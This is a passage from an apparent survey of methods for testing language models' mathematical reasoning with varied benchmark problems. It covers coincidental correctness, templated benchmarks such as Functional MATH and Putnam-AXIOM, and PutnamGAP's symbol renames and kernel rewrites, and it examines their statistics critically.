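This is also the share of letters that are not E. A model could count five such letters in SIXTEEN, divide by seven and answer 5/7 without working out any arrangements. The shortcut works for every word length, so testing more words from this template would not expose it.

Adding a third E would make the shortcut fail. In a seven-letter word, there are 35 ways to place three E's, and in 10 of these no two are adjacent, so the right answer is 2/7. The shortcut gives 4/7. GPT-4 solved the original problem but only one of its three new versions, so it was probably not using this shortcut consistently.

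**Squares divisible by 5.** A restricted list of values, like a fixed relationship, can let a wrong method pass. One *VAR-MATH* template is based on counting the perfect squares below 2,023 that are divisible by 5. The largest perfect square below 2,023 is $44^2$, and eight of the numbers from 1 to 44 are multiples of 5, so the answer is 8. The template also uses 3, 7, 11 and 13 in place of 5. All five values are prime, and a square is divisible by a prime exactly when its root is. The template would therefore never expose a model that wrongly applied this rule to every number. If the value were 4, that model would answer 11, the number of multiples of 4 up to 44. The correct answer is 22, because the square of every even number is divisible by 4.

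### Coincidental correctness in software testing

A faulty program can also give the right answer, which software engineers call *coincidental correctness*. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard model in which a fault becomes visible only if the program reaches the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state (the values it is storing), and the corruption propagates to the output. A test can pass if any one of these conditions fails.

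Their example is a program that finds the median of three numbers. One line copies the second number where it should copy the first. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the program never reaches that line. With 3, 3 and 5, it reaches the line, but the first two numbers are equal, so it still returns the correct median. With 2, 1 and 3, the program returns 1 instead of 2.

A wrong intermediate value can also disappear before it reaches the output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3. The program then takes the remainder after division by 4. Starting from 5, the faulty program gets 15 and the correct one gets 7, but both leave a remainder of 3. Starting from 4, the remainders are 0 and 2, so the fault shows. It is invisible for every positive odd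 number, so a test using three random positive whole numbers would miss it about one time in eight.

*An Analysis of Test Data Selection Criteria Using the RELAY Model* (Richardson and Thompson, 1987) gives conditions that test values must meet to reveal an error in a program. Suppose a program computes $u \times v$ where it should compute $b \times v$. The test needs $u \ne b$, so that the error arises, and $v \ne 0$, so that the multiplication does not erase it. Any later steps add further conditions. Similarly, if a model might confuse the number of shelves with the number of boxes in a word problem, the two numbers must differ, and nothing later in the problem should cancel the difference.

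In *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, Hierons applies the same reasoning to rules that change at a threshold. Suppose a customer who buys at least $b$ units of water gets 20 percent off electricity. A tester would naturally check the threshold with a customer who buys exactly $b$ units of water. If that customer buys no electricity, the discount is worth nothing, so the bill is correct even if the program sets the threshold far too high. Hierons calls this *predictable* coincidental correctness, because the tester could have known in advance that the test was useless. In a useful test, the bill with the discount must differ from the bill without it, so the customer must buy some electricity.

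Hierons adds that the difference must be large enough that rounding doesn't hide it. This matters for language models too, because some benchmarks accept approximate answers. Mondorf and colleagues, for example, allow an error of about 1 percent on financial and engineering problems. Under that rule, a problem about $1,000 invested for two years at 3 percent would not distinguish simple from compound interest, because the totals are $1,060 and $1,060.90. Ten years at 10 percent would distinguish them, because the totals are $2,000 and about $2,594.

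Estimates of how common coincidental correctness is in software vary widely. Abou Assi and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Masri and others, which covered 19,873 tests of small Java programs with artificial faults. In 15.7 percent of the tests, the fault corrupted the program's state but the output was still right. In another 56.4 percent, the program ran the faulty code without corrupting its state. The share of tests that passed despite corruption differed greatly among the 148 faulty programs. It was 99.3 percent for one program and zero for 41.

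Abou Assi and colleagues studied 395 real faults in six Java libraries. They counted 930 failing tests and 35,466 that passed despite a corrupted state, or 38 for every failure. The ratio drops to 7.2 without one library, the Closure compiler. About 30 percent of the tests that called the faulty part of the program passed despite corruption, whether or not Closure is included.

Jahangirova and colleagues used the same collection of faults but got a very different result. They generated new tests and checked whether the corruption was still visible when the faulty method, a small unit of the program, finished running. It almost always was, and the rate of hidden errors for real faults was 0 percent. When they checked only the whole program's final output, which they could do for Closure, the rate was 11.4 percent.

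Abou Assi and colleagues got a consistent result in a smaller experiment, where the corruption always vanished after the program had left the faulty method. They also found that tests which passed despite corruption tended to involve more steps between the fault and the output, including more remainders and conditions. These steps can lose information by turning different values into the same one.

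These percentages don't carry over to language models, but the mechanism does. A benchmark that checks only the final answer is like a test that checks only a program's final output. In Mang and colleagues' probability example, adding the numerator and denominator hid the difference between 9/20 and 7/22, because both sums are 29. Asking for the fraction itself would have revealed the error without changing the numbers.

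### A procedure for choosing parameters and ranges

Software can search for numbers on which a model fails, as Mondorf and colleagues did with seven open-weight models from 2024. Their program changes the entries in a template one at a time and keeps the versions that appear hardest for the model. It estimates difficulty by how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on 200 instances of the same template that the model answered correctly. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much as it did with randomly drawn entries.

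This shows that random draws can make a model look more reliable than it is, but not that the model uses a wrong method. In the examples they examined, instances of medium difficulty typically led to minor arithmetic errors, which can also happen with a valid method. An instance with easy numbers can distinguish a valid method from a wrong one, as long as the two give different answers.

Asking a language model to invent such instances is also risky. *SenseMath* (2026) tested whether models could write matched pairs of problems in which a quick numerical trick helps with one but not the other. Depending on the model, 33 to 62 percent of the attempts failed because the trick did not work even in the problem meant for it. Models also made mistakes in the answers. The tricks were legitimate shortcuts, not invalid methods, but writing these pairs and inventing instances that make a wrong method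 fail both require understanding when a rule applies.

It is safer to compute the answers directly:

1. Write the valid method as a formula or a short program, and do the same for every wrong method under suspicion. Include the original answer as a constant.
2. List every quantity in the problem, including those the original holds fixed, such as the number of E's or the cyclists' combined speed. Let these vary as well, and check that the formula for the right answer still holds.
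3. Apply the template's rules, then run all the methods on every combination that remains, or on a large random sample if there are too many. Record how often each wrong method agrees with the valid one. If it always agrees, relax a rule or change what the question asks for.
4. Choose some instances on which all the methods give different answers, so that a wrong answer points to one of them. The differences must be larger than any rounding or tolerance in the scoring.
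5. Keep the numbers about as easy to calculate with as the original ones.
6. Add a few random instances from wide ranges, in case the model uses a wrong method that nobody has thought of.
7. Include a new instance from the coincidence set as a control. A model that relies on the suspected method should pass this one and fail the discriminating instances.

For the cyclists, speeds of 12 and 15 miles per hour meet these requirements better than 20 and 5 because they are closer to the original 18 and 12. The right answer is then 20 miles, whereas multiplying Alicia's speed by 1.5 gives 18, multiplying it by the ratio of the speeds gives 9.6, and recalling the original answer gives 27. Speeds of 10 and 20 can serve as the control for the 1.5-hour method, which correctly gives 15 miles at those speeds.

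## Turning a published problem into a template

The procedure for choosing numbers requires a template, but most published problems don't come with one. Someone has to decide which parts of the problem can change, find a rule for calculating the new answer and make sure that every version still makes sense. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a variant with the wrong reference answer, or with no answer. The model is then marked wrong because of an error in the template.

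### Functional MATH

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues converted part of the MATH benchmark by rewriting each problem as three short pieces of code, or functions. One of their examples involves two spinners. The first has four equal sections labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second has five labelled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The problem asks for the probability that the two results multiply to a two-digit even number, and the answer is 7/20. The functions divide the work as follows:

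- *inputs* draws the values that vary. Here they are the labels on the spinners and the number of digits in the product, which can be any even number from 2 to 10.
- *problem* inserts those values into the text.
- *solution* computes the answer from the same values. It goes through every pair of labels, counts the products that qualify and divides by the number of pairs.

The draws depend on a *seed*, a starting value that makes random choices repeatable. Srivastava and colleagues compute each seed from the text of the original problem and the name of a month, such as "Dec-2023". Running all the templates for one month produces a *snapshot*, a full set of instances that can replace the original benchmark in existing scoring software.

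They planned to release three snapshots every quarter and never publish the code. Withholding the code prevents developers from using the templates to generate unlimited practice problems, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting any templates except the two in the paper.

Suppose a model solves $S$ of the $N$ original problems, and $F$ of those problems in every snapshot as well. Its *static accuracy* is $S/N$ and its *functional accuracy* is $F/N$. The *reasoning gap* is the percentage decrease from the first to the second:

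$$\text{gap} = \frac{S - F}{S} \times 100\%.$$

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 original problems (26.0 percent) and solved 541 (10.8 percent) in the original version and all three snapshots. Its accuracy fell by only about 15 percentage points, but its gap, which is measured relative to its original accuracy, was 58.35 percent. A model gets no credit for a problem if it makes a mistake in any snapshot, so even a model that uses a valid method will show a gap if it makes occasional mistakes.

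GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the models tested, and the largest was 80.31 percent. Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as full memorisation. The gap was close to its final value with one snapshot and settled after three. It was also larger on harder problems. They attribute this to more memorisation, but harder problems also leave more room for slips.

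The templates cover 2,060 of the 5,000 problems, or 41.2 percent. Srivastava and colleagues chose the problems that a group of 13 models could solve in their original form. A problem can count towards $F$ only if the model solves its original form, so the remaining problems could not affect these models' results. A stronger model, or the same models with better prompts, would solve some problems that have no template.

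The team could not generalise some problems in this selection, so every snapshot of them repeated the original text. These problems account for 239 of GPT-4's 541 successes. Without them, GPT-4 solved 1,060 originals and still solved 302 of those when they were varied, a gap of 71.5 percent.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that the gaps would probably shrink with more sophisticated prompting. They gave the models a few solved examples and did not ask for step-by-step working. GPT-4 failed almost three-quarters of the original problems this way. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 87.92 percent on MATH for GPT-4 with a more elaborate method. The gaps are therefore evidence about 2023 models answering with little or no working, and may be a poor guide to how the same models perform when they reason at length.

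Where MATH had a faulty reference answer, the team corrected it in the template. For example, one problem asks for the area between two circles in terms of $\pi$, but its reference answer is $99\pi$ followed by "square inches", which the question did not ask for. Such a problem adds to a model's gap if the model matches the faulty reference, because the model then passes the original and fails the corrected versions. It doesn't add to the gap of a model that answers the original correctly, because that model is marked wrong on the original.

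The spinner template is also faulty, because its text always says that the first spinner has "four equal sections" but the code can add up to five more labels. Many instances therefore list more labels than sections. Some also involve very large numbers, since a ten-digit product requires labels of about five digits. GPT-4 answered "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original was spurious. It may have been, but "no solution" is also a reasonable response to a problem that contradicts itself.

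A shortcut can give the right answer every time on the other printed template, the one for the letters of SIXTEEN. Both printed templates therefore have a weakness, but two are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are among the rest.

### Putnam-AXIOM

Gulati and colleagues applied the same approach to much harder problems from the Putnam, an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. Their benchmark contains 522 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2023, and they wrote templates for 100 of them. In 37 templates, both the constants and the variable names change. In the other 63, only the names change, so the answer stays the same. They also reworded the problem statements.

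One problem whose constants were changed asks how many points on a grid, with coordinates from 0 to 2011, cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. In the variant, the coordinates run to 4680 and the answer is 23,398. For coordinates up to $N$, the answer is $5N - 2$.

On the 100 original problems that have variants, o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 51 percent. It scored 43 percent on the variants, so the paired drop is 8 points. The abstract reports a drop of 19.6 points on "the paired Variations", but the accuracy it gives for the model, 41.9 percent, is the score on all 522 problems.

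| Model | 100 originals | Their variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% | −8 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 33% | 24% | −9 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% | −8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% | −1 |

The different starting sets do not fully explain the discrepancy. A drop of 19.6 points from 41.9 leaves 22.3 percent, far below the 43 percent in the paired results. The 8-point figure is better to use because it compares the same problems before and after the change. Of the 21 models in the paired results, 18 lost accuracy on the variants, two stayed level and one gained a point.

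Gulati and colleagues do not report separate results for the two types of change, so the drop is hard to interpret. If new names had no effect, all of o1-preview's loss would come from the 37 problems with new constants, and its score on those would fall by about 22 points. If both types had the same effect, its score would fall by 8 points in each group. An earlier draft of *Putnam-AXIOM* had 52 varied problems, half of them with new constants, and reported a relative decline of about 30 percent for o1-preview. The published scores give a relative decline of 16 percent, with new constants in only 37 percent of the problems. The larger decline in the draft is consistent with constants mattering more than names, but the two versions also contain different problems.

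The split also matters for detecting recall, because a model that recognises a problem and repeats the published answer will be right on all 63 problems where only the names change. Gulati and colleagues simulated contamination by fine-tuning a model until it had largely memorised the originals. Its accuracy rose from 23 to 80 percent on the originals and from 12 to 33 percent on the variants.

They emphasise how far the variants lagged behind, but the score on the variants nearly tripled, which shows that they protect only partly against contamination. The renaming and rewording did block some recall. Even if all 33 successes were on variants with unchanged answers, the model failed 30 of those 63 variants. It failed only 20 originals, so on at least ten problems it solved the original but failed a variant with the same answer.

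### Problems that resist templating

Gulati and colleagues left most of their 522 problems without a template. The obstacles they list are constants specific to the problem, solutions that don't generalise, questions without constants, and questions without an answer that software can check. Srivastava and colleagues encountered some problems that were already as general as possible and others so specific that only one version exists.

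A 2016 Putnam problem is hard to turn into a template. It asks for which $n$ the following is true: for every $m$ that shares no factor with $n$, some rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to $n$, applied twice, has the same effect as multiplying by $m$ and keeping the remainder after division by $n$. The only number a tester could vary is the "twice", and finding the answer for "three times" would require a new theorem.

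Other problems have constants that depend on each other. A 1989 problem asks for $|z|$, the distance of the complex number $z$ from zero, when

$$11z^{10} + 10iz^9 + 10iz - 11 = 0.$$

The answer is 1 for every solution $z$, and it stays 1 if 11 and 10 are replaced with any other positive numbers, as long as the first is larger than the second. If they are replaced with 1 and 2, one solution has $|z|$ close to 2 while others still have $|z| = 1$, so the question no longer has a single answer. A template that keeps the first number larger avoids this, but its answer is always 1, so a model that assumes $|z| = 1$ without justification would be right on every instance. GPT-4o made that assumption on the original problem, failed to find any solution to the resulting equations and answered 1 anyway.

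Proofs are harder still, because a program cannot check them by comparing final answers. Gulati and colleagues therefore added a small final step to 221 of the 522 problems, a change they call *modified boxing*. The numbers $n$ that satisfy the 2016 problem are 1, followed by 2, 6, 10 and so on in steps of four. In the modified version, the model must give the sum of the first $k$ of them, which is $2k^2 - 4k + 3$. A program can check this formula, but a model that finds the pattern from small cases gets the same credit as one that proves it.

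Sometimes the added step tests less than it appears to. A 1985 problem asks for the smallest number $k$ of non-zero coefficients that the polynomial $(x - m_1)\cdots(x - m_5)$ can have when the $m_i are different integers, and for five integers that achieve this minimum. The modified version asks for $k$ plus the sum of the five integers. The minimum $k$ is 3, and every set that achieves it has the form $-b, -a, 0, a, b$, which adds up to zero, so the answer is also 3. A model can therefore give the right answer without finding the five integers.

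*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) avoids the coverage problem by using changes that don't require a formula that holds for every choice of constants. It gives each of 1,051 Putnam problems four sets of new names and one rewritten version.

### Templates written by software

Writing templates by hand is slow. Seven people did most of the conversion for Functional MATH, and Yao and colleagues derived and verified every answer formula in their competition templates by hand. *Executable Functional Abstractions* (2025) uses a language model to write templates. The model reads a problem with its worked solution and writes many candidate programs, and automatic tests reject those that lack the properties of a proper template.

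Barker and colleagues automated the process for arithmetic word problems in June 2026. In one of their examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. GPT-OSS 120B, the model that writes their variants, extracts the formula, which is April's number plus April's number divided by 2. A program checks that the formula gives 72. The model then lists the conditions that new values must meet and proposes replacing 48 with 30 and 2 with 5. The program computes the new answer, $30 + 30/5 = 36$.

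The wording of the problem must change to match the new numbers. If 2 becomes 5, "half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", because "5 clips in May" would describe a different problem. A number may also appear twice, as in a problem that gives the capacity of some chairs as two people and later mentions that the rest "each had two people", so both phrases must change. The model therefore lists the exact phrases to replace, and a program replaces only those. A final automatic audit removes variants with leftover old phrases, missing new values or visibly broken wording.

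Barker and colleagues started only from problems that GPT-OSS had solved. The table shows how many variants passed the checks and how accurately each model answered them.

| Collection | Source problems | Variants kept | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek-R1 70B | Gemma4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,885 | 732 (39%) | 87.8% | 80.6% | 74.2% |
| MAWPS | 1,700 | 1,597 (94%) | 98.8% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
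| MultiArith | 593 | 570 (96%) | 100% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

They measure every drop from 100 percent, but only GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems. Gemma4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 GSM8K problems in the study, so it must have failed at least 258 of the 1,885 source problems in their original form. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-R1 must have failed at least 226. Some of the problems they failed may be among the 732 that survived, so the true drops for these two models could be much smaller than the reported 25.8 and 19.4 points.

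GPT-OSS's drop of 12.2 points has a fairer baseline, but faulty variants may have caused part of it. Barker and colleagues print, as a valid example, a variant in which each table at a wedding needs "$3 place settings" at $12 each. The recomputed answer is right for three place settings, and most readers would guess what the text means, but none of the checks caught the stray dollar sign. The researchers acknowledge that they relied mainly on automatic checks, and that cut-off or unreadable output may explain some of the apparent failures.

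The automatic method is fast, taking about 17 seconds per MAWPS problem on a large server. However, it covers simply worded problems better, since its checks removed 61 percent of the GSM8K problems but only about 5 percent of the others. Hand-written templates can handle harder mathematics, but they also exclude any problem their writers can't generalise. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) extends the approach to 180 olympiad-level problems, each with a symbolic version of its solution steps that software can use to generate variants.

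### Checking a template

Four checks find most of the faults described above, and each of them has a blind spot.

1. **Put the original values into the template and compare the result with the published answer.** This finds copying errors and many wrong formulas, but it tests only one point. A MATH problem asks for the smallest positive $n$ at which $p(n) = n^2 - n + 41$ and $p(n+1)$ share a factor greater than 1, and the answer is 41. Someone who replaces 41 with $c$ might assume that the answer is always $c$. That works for every odd prime, but for $c = 35$ the answer is 5, because $p(5) = 55$ and $p(6) = 65$. The check also misleads when the published answer is wrong, since a correct template then fails and a faulty one may pass. And it says nothing about the code that draws new values. The spinner template returns 7/20 for the original labels, but its two-digit version always puts a 6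 or an 8 on the first spinner, so it can never draw the original labels itself.

2. **Generate many instances and test every constraint.** A program can confirm that counts are whole, that lengths are positive and that the first coefficient in the 1989 problem is larger than the second. It can't test a condition that nobody wrote down. A template author who overlooked the rule about the coefficients would see no warning.

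3. **Have an independent solver answer the instances.** The solver should use a different method from the template's own formula. In *OMEGA* (2025), for example, programs find answers by searching a grid or listing every possibility. Trying $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on would expose the mistake with $c = 35$ at once. But a solver that takes its values from the template's code will repeat any mismatch between the code and the text. In the spinner problem, it would count all the listed labels and agree with the template, because neither program reads the word "four". A language model can work from the text instead, but its disagreement should prompt a closer look and not automatic removal. Otherwise the tester may discard valid problems simply because models find them hard. The solver should also not be the model that wrote the template, since it may misread the problem the same way twice.

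4. **Read a sample of the finished problems.** A careful reader would notice the extra labels on the spinner and the "$3 place settings". Rare faults can still escape. If one instance in ten is faulty, a random sample of 30 will contain no faulty instance about 4 percent of the time, and if one in a hundred is faulty, about 74 percent of the time.

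## Renaming symbols and moving a solution plan to a new setting

A *surface rename* changes only the names of the variables in a problem, whereas a template mostly changes the numbers. It tests whether a model keeps track of what each symbol stands for. For example, if a problem calls the volume of a tank "surfacearea", the solver has to treat "surfacearea" as a volume throughout. A *kernel rewrite* changes the setting and the answer but ideally preserves the high-level plan of the solution, to test whether the model can apply that plan to a different problem.

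*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* applies both changes to the 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. The collection, PutnamGAP, has 6,306 problems, consisting of the originals plus four renamed versions and one kernel rewrite of each. The researchers posted the first version in August 2025, and their 2026 revision covers newer models and difficulty.

### How PutnamGAP changes a problem

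A problem from 1938 involves a buoy made from a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. The problem is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. If the cylinder has radius $r$ and height $h$, the volume is $V = \frac{5}{3}\pi r^2 h$, and the best ratio $h/r$ is $\frac{2}{5}\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89. The four renames replace the symbols as follows.

| Kind of rename | $V$ | $r$ | $h$ |
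|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume | radius | altitude |
| Unrelated words | calendar | monument | daybreak |
| Misleading | surfacearea | perimeterlength | depthvalue |
| Random letters | mnbvcxza | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd |

But these symbols appear only in the worked solution. The buoy question contains none, so its four "renamed" versions are identical to the original. If a model solved the original but failed one of these versions, that would show only that it doesn't solve the problem every time. The researchers do not report how many problems are like this. Scoring them separately would have given a useful measure of how much a model's results vary by chance.

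In the kernel rewrite, the buoy has a single cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and the flat bottom of the cylinder counts towards the surface. The plan has the same five steps as before: write the area and volume in terms of $r$ and $h$, use the fixed area to eliminate one of them, differentiate, check the endpoints and state the best ratio. With $k = h/r$, the answer is now the solution of

$$15k^3 - 32k^2 + 96k - 128 = 0,$$

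which is about 1.55.

OpenAI's o3 proposed the new names, and a program rejected any that the problem already used. For the kernel rewrites, o3 broke the official solution into a network of claims and described each step in general terms, such as "square always ≥ 0". It then replaced one of the starting objects, updated the later steps to match and turned the final result into a new question. Five runs of o3 judged each rewrite, and all five had to approve it twice in a row. If any of them objected, o3 repaired the rewrite and the five runs judged it again, for up to 15 rounds. All 1,051 rewrites passed, 987 of them without repair.

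The researchers calculate that a faulty rewrite had less than one chance in ten billion of passing. They assume that each judge wrongly accepts a faulty rewrite 4 percent of the time, independently of the others. But the judges were all the same model with the same prompt, so they could easily make the same mistakes. The 4 percent comes from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites, which found one wrong decision. Such an audit can only find good rewrites that the judges rejected, so it doesn't measure how often they accept faulty ones. The researchers also checked a tenth of the accepted rewrites by hand and found no substantive errors.

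At least one faulty rewrite seems to have passed. A 1939 problem defines three infinite series,

$$u = 1 + \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^6}{6!} + \cdots, \quad v = x + \frac{x^4}{4!} + \cdots, \quad w = \frac{x^2}{2!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} + \cdots,$$

and asks for a proof that $u^3 + v^3 + w^3 - 3uvw = 1$. The rewrite, as printed, changes the first term of $u$ from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the same expression equals 8. It does equal 8 at $x = 0$, but at $x = 3$ it is about 14.1. The researchers present o3's failure to prove this false statement as an example of a model losing the plan.

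### What the scores show

The researchers gave every version once to each of 18 models from 2024 and 2025. Language models graded the solutions, marking the 803 proofs strictly and the 248 calculations mainly by the final answer. The table gives the percentage that each of five models solved.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated words | Misleading | Random letters | Kernel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
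| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Renaming lowered o3's score by at most 4.7 percentage points, whereas the kernel rewrites lowered it by 12.9. The researchers conclude that this weakness does not fade in stronger models, which is true of the drop in percentage points but not of the drop as a share of the original score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, lost 19 percent of its score on the kernel rewrites, the smallest share among the 18 models, while Claude Opus 4 lost 48 percent.

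The researchers also report a *capability-loss rate*. If a model solves $b$ problems only in their original version and $s$ problems in both versions, the rate is

$$\frac{b}{b+s},$$

the share of solved originals that the model fails after the change. The median across the models was 40 percent for renames and 70 percent for kernel rewrites.

These rates look alarming compared with the drops in score because they count the problems a model loses and ignore the ones it gains. A model with a 60 percent chance of solving each of several equally hard problems would have a loss rate of about 40 percent even if the variants were identical to the originals.

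Chance of this kind probably explains most of the losses under descriptive names. The models solved 28.3 percent of the original problems on average and failed 30 percent of those after the renaming, which on its own would lower the average score by about 8.5 points. The score fell by only 0.8 points, so the models must have gained nearly as many problems as they lost. Under kernel rewrites, they failed 57 percent of the problems they had originally solved, a loss of about 16 points, and the average score fell by 10 points. Chance therefore can't explain why scores fell so much more under kernel rewrites.

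To avoid this problem, researchers can count both the problems a model solves only in their original form and those it solves only in their changed form. *MathAdv* (2026) reports both counts for theorem-proving problems that experts reformulated without changing the underlying mathematics. For most models, the first count was higher. DeepSeek-R1 and Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised theorem prover, solved several problems only in the original form and none only in the new one.

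A model can fail a renamed problem without confusing the symbols. When PutnamGAP's names were misleading, 63 percent of Claude Opus 4's new failures were fragments, either under 200 characters long or less than a quarter as long as its original solution. With descriptive names, the figure was 2 percent. In a pilot on 100 problems with random letters as names, a short instruction to restore clear names raised o3's score from 48 to 58 percent. That suggests the names caused some of the failures, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

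### Whether the rewritten problems are harder

The buoy shows why it is hard to interpret a drop on kernel rewrites. In the original problem, the surface area is

$$S = 2\pi r h + 2\pi r\sqrt{h^2 + r^2}.$$

Moving $2\pi rh$ to the left and squaring puts $4\pi^2r^2h^2$ on both sides, so the $h^2$ terms cancel and $h$ is a simple fraction involving $r$. In the kernel rewrite, these terms no longer cancel. A solver who follows the same plan gets a quadratic in $h$ and eventually a cubic with no neat solution. A model could therefore transfer the plan perfectly and still fail in the algebra.

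The researchers accept that some rewrites are harder than the originals and that this probably increases the drop in accuracy. To test how much this matters, they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the two versions of each problem, together with their solutions. They did not tell it which version was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 537 pairs equal in difficulty, 487 rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 21.5 to 18.1 percent, and 17 of the 18 models lost accuracy. No kind of rename caused a drop of more than 2.0 points on the same problems.

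A separate check used only the 333 pairs in which neither the problem nor the solution had more than doubled or halved in length. On these pairs, scores fell by 5.6 points for the kernel rewrites and by no more than 3.1 points for any kind of rename.

This reply is reasonable, but it supports a much smaller effect than the full results suggest. Since the average drop over all the problems was 10 points, it must have been roughly 17 points on the pairs that the judge did not rate equal. On the equal pairs, the kernel rewrites caused a drop only 1.4 points larger than the worst kind of rename did. The researchers also acknowledge that neither a model's rating nor the length of a text fully measures difficulty. They point out that kernel rewrites caused larger drops at every level of original difficulty, but this doesn't show that the rewrites were as easy as the originals, because an easy problem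 can have a hard rewrite.

Their case studies are no clearer. They print four problems that o3 solved in their original form but failed after a kernel rewrite, and one is the false statement about infinite series. Another originally offered a choice between a question about determinants and one about quadratic polynomials. o3 answered the one about polynomials, but the rewrite is about determinants, so its correct answer didn't show that it could produce the plan the rewrite needs.

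A third original problem asks for the length of a curve. The rewrite asks for the length of "the segment" between two points, and o3 gave the straight-line distance (about 0.475) instead of the distance along the curve (about 0.479). The researchers classify this as a planning failure, but "segment" usually means a straight line.

The fourth rewrite moves a problem about a curve in the plane to a surface in any number of dimensions. o3 reduced the new problem to the plane by making a false claim about symmetry. This may be a failure to transfer the plan, but the rewrite also adds a step, because the original problem did not require that reduction.

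A change of setting may also require knowledge that the model lacks. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) introduces 144 pairs of problems that are solved by the same steps but come from two different sciences. In one pair, the first problem asks for the pressure of a gas and the second for the acidity of a solution. To solve either, the model must recall a formula, put in the values and calculate. If a model solves one and fails the other, *IsoSci* attributes the failure to missing knowledge, whereas PutnamGAP would suggest that the model failed to transfer the plan. The acidity problem also requires a square root and a logarithm, so the failure could equally be in the calculation.

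Part of the difficulty is that a plan can be more or less general. A large share of textbook exercises fit the plan of recalling a formula, putting in values and calculating, and most problems that ask for a maximum would fit the five steps for the buoy. The more loosely a tester describes the plan, the more the rewritten problem can differ from the original in other ways.

Recall could also contribute to the drop. PutnamGAP shares 518 of its problems with Putnam-AXIOM. Kernel rewrites lowered scores by an average of 12.1 points on these problems, compared with 7.7 points on the other 533. Models that partly remembered solutions to the more widely available problems would show this pattern. But the two groups may also differ in difficulty or type, so the comparison is only suggestive.

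Models outside the original 18 also show the drop. On a sample of 100 problems, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave usable answers to both the original and the kernel rewrite in 76 cases. Its accuracy on these fell from 56.6 to 32.9 percent, with 24 problems solved only in the original version and 6 only in the rewrite. Its accuracy fell 11.8 points when symbols were renamed to random letters and 3.5 points when they were given descriptive names, though a drop as small as 3.5 could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested three times and its accuracy fell by between 19.5 and 26.4 points on the kernel rewrites, so an unlucky run doesn't explain its drop. Neither model's results separate the harder rewrites from the others.

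Intel's DeepMath agent, which can run Python code as it works, showed a different pattern. It solved 27.5 percent of 40 original problems, 20 percent of the kernel rewrites and between 15 and 22.5 percent of the renamed versions. With so few problems, all of these differences could be due to chance.

### Giving a model the start of a solution

The researchers also support their explanation with a further experiment. They took variants that a model had failed after solving the original, and posed each one again in up to three ways: alone, with the start of an expert solution up to its first equation, or, for renames only, with the start of the model's own correct solution to the original, translated into the new names. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows what percentage of the failures they then solved.

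| Change | Variant alone | Expert start | Model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 26.7 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Unrelated words | 22.8 | 41.3 | 30.7 |
| Misleading | 24.8 | 37.6 | 30.1 |
| Random letters | 23.6 | 35.3 | 22.7 |
| Kernel rewrite | 15.8 | 23.3 | Not applicable |

The experiment is too small to show that an expert start helps less with kernel rewrites than with renamed problems. In direct comparisons on renamed problems, 90 attempts succeeded only with the expert start and 28 only without it. For kernel rewrites the counts were 15 and 6, a difference that is not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that an expert start often repairs failures on renamed problems but has little effect on kernel failures. But if it had helped exactly as much with kernel rewrites as with renames, those 21 kernel cases would have split about 16 to 5, which is close to the observed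 result.

With the expert's start, 75 attempts succeeded that failed with the model's own, while 36 succeeded only with the model's own. This also fits poorly with the idea that renaming mainly makes models lose track of symbols, because both starts used the new names and so should have helped about equally. The researchers read 12 cases closely and found that the expert start often supplied part of the plan, such as the general form of the answer. This might help with any hard problem, renamed or not, and the researchers did not test expert starts on original problems that a model had failed.

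Two details complicate the comparison. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, did better with its own start than with the expert's on all four kinds of rename. The translation software also sometimes garbled the text. In one problem where $a$ was a variable, it replaced the article "a" as well, producing "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

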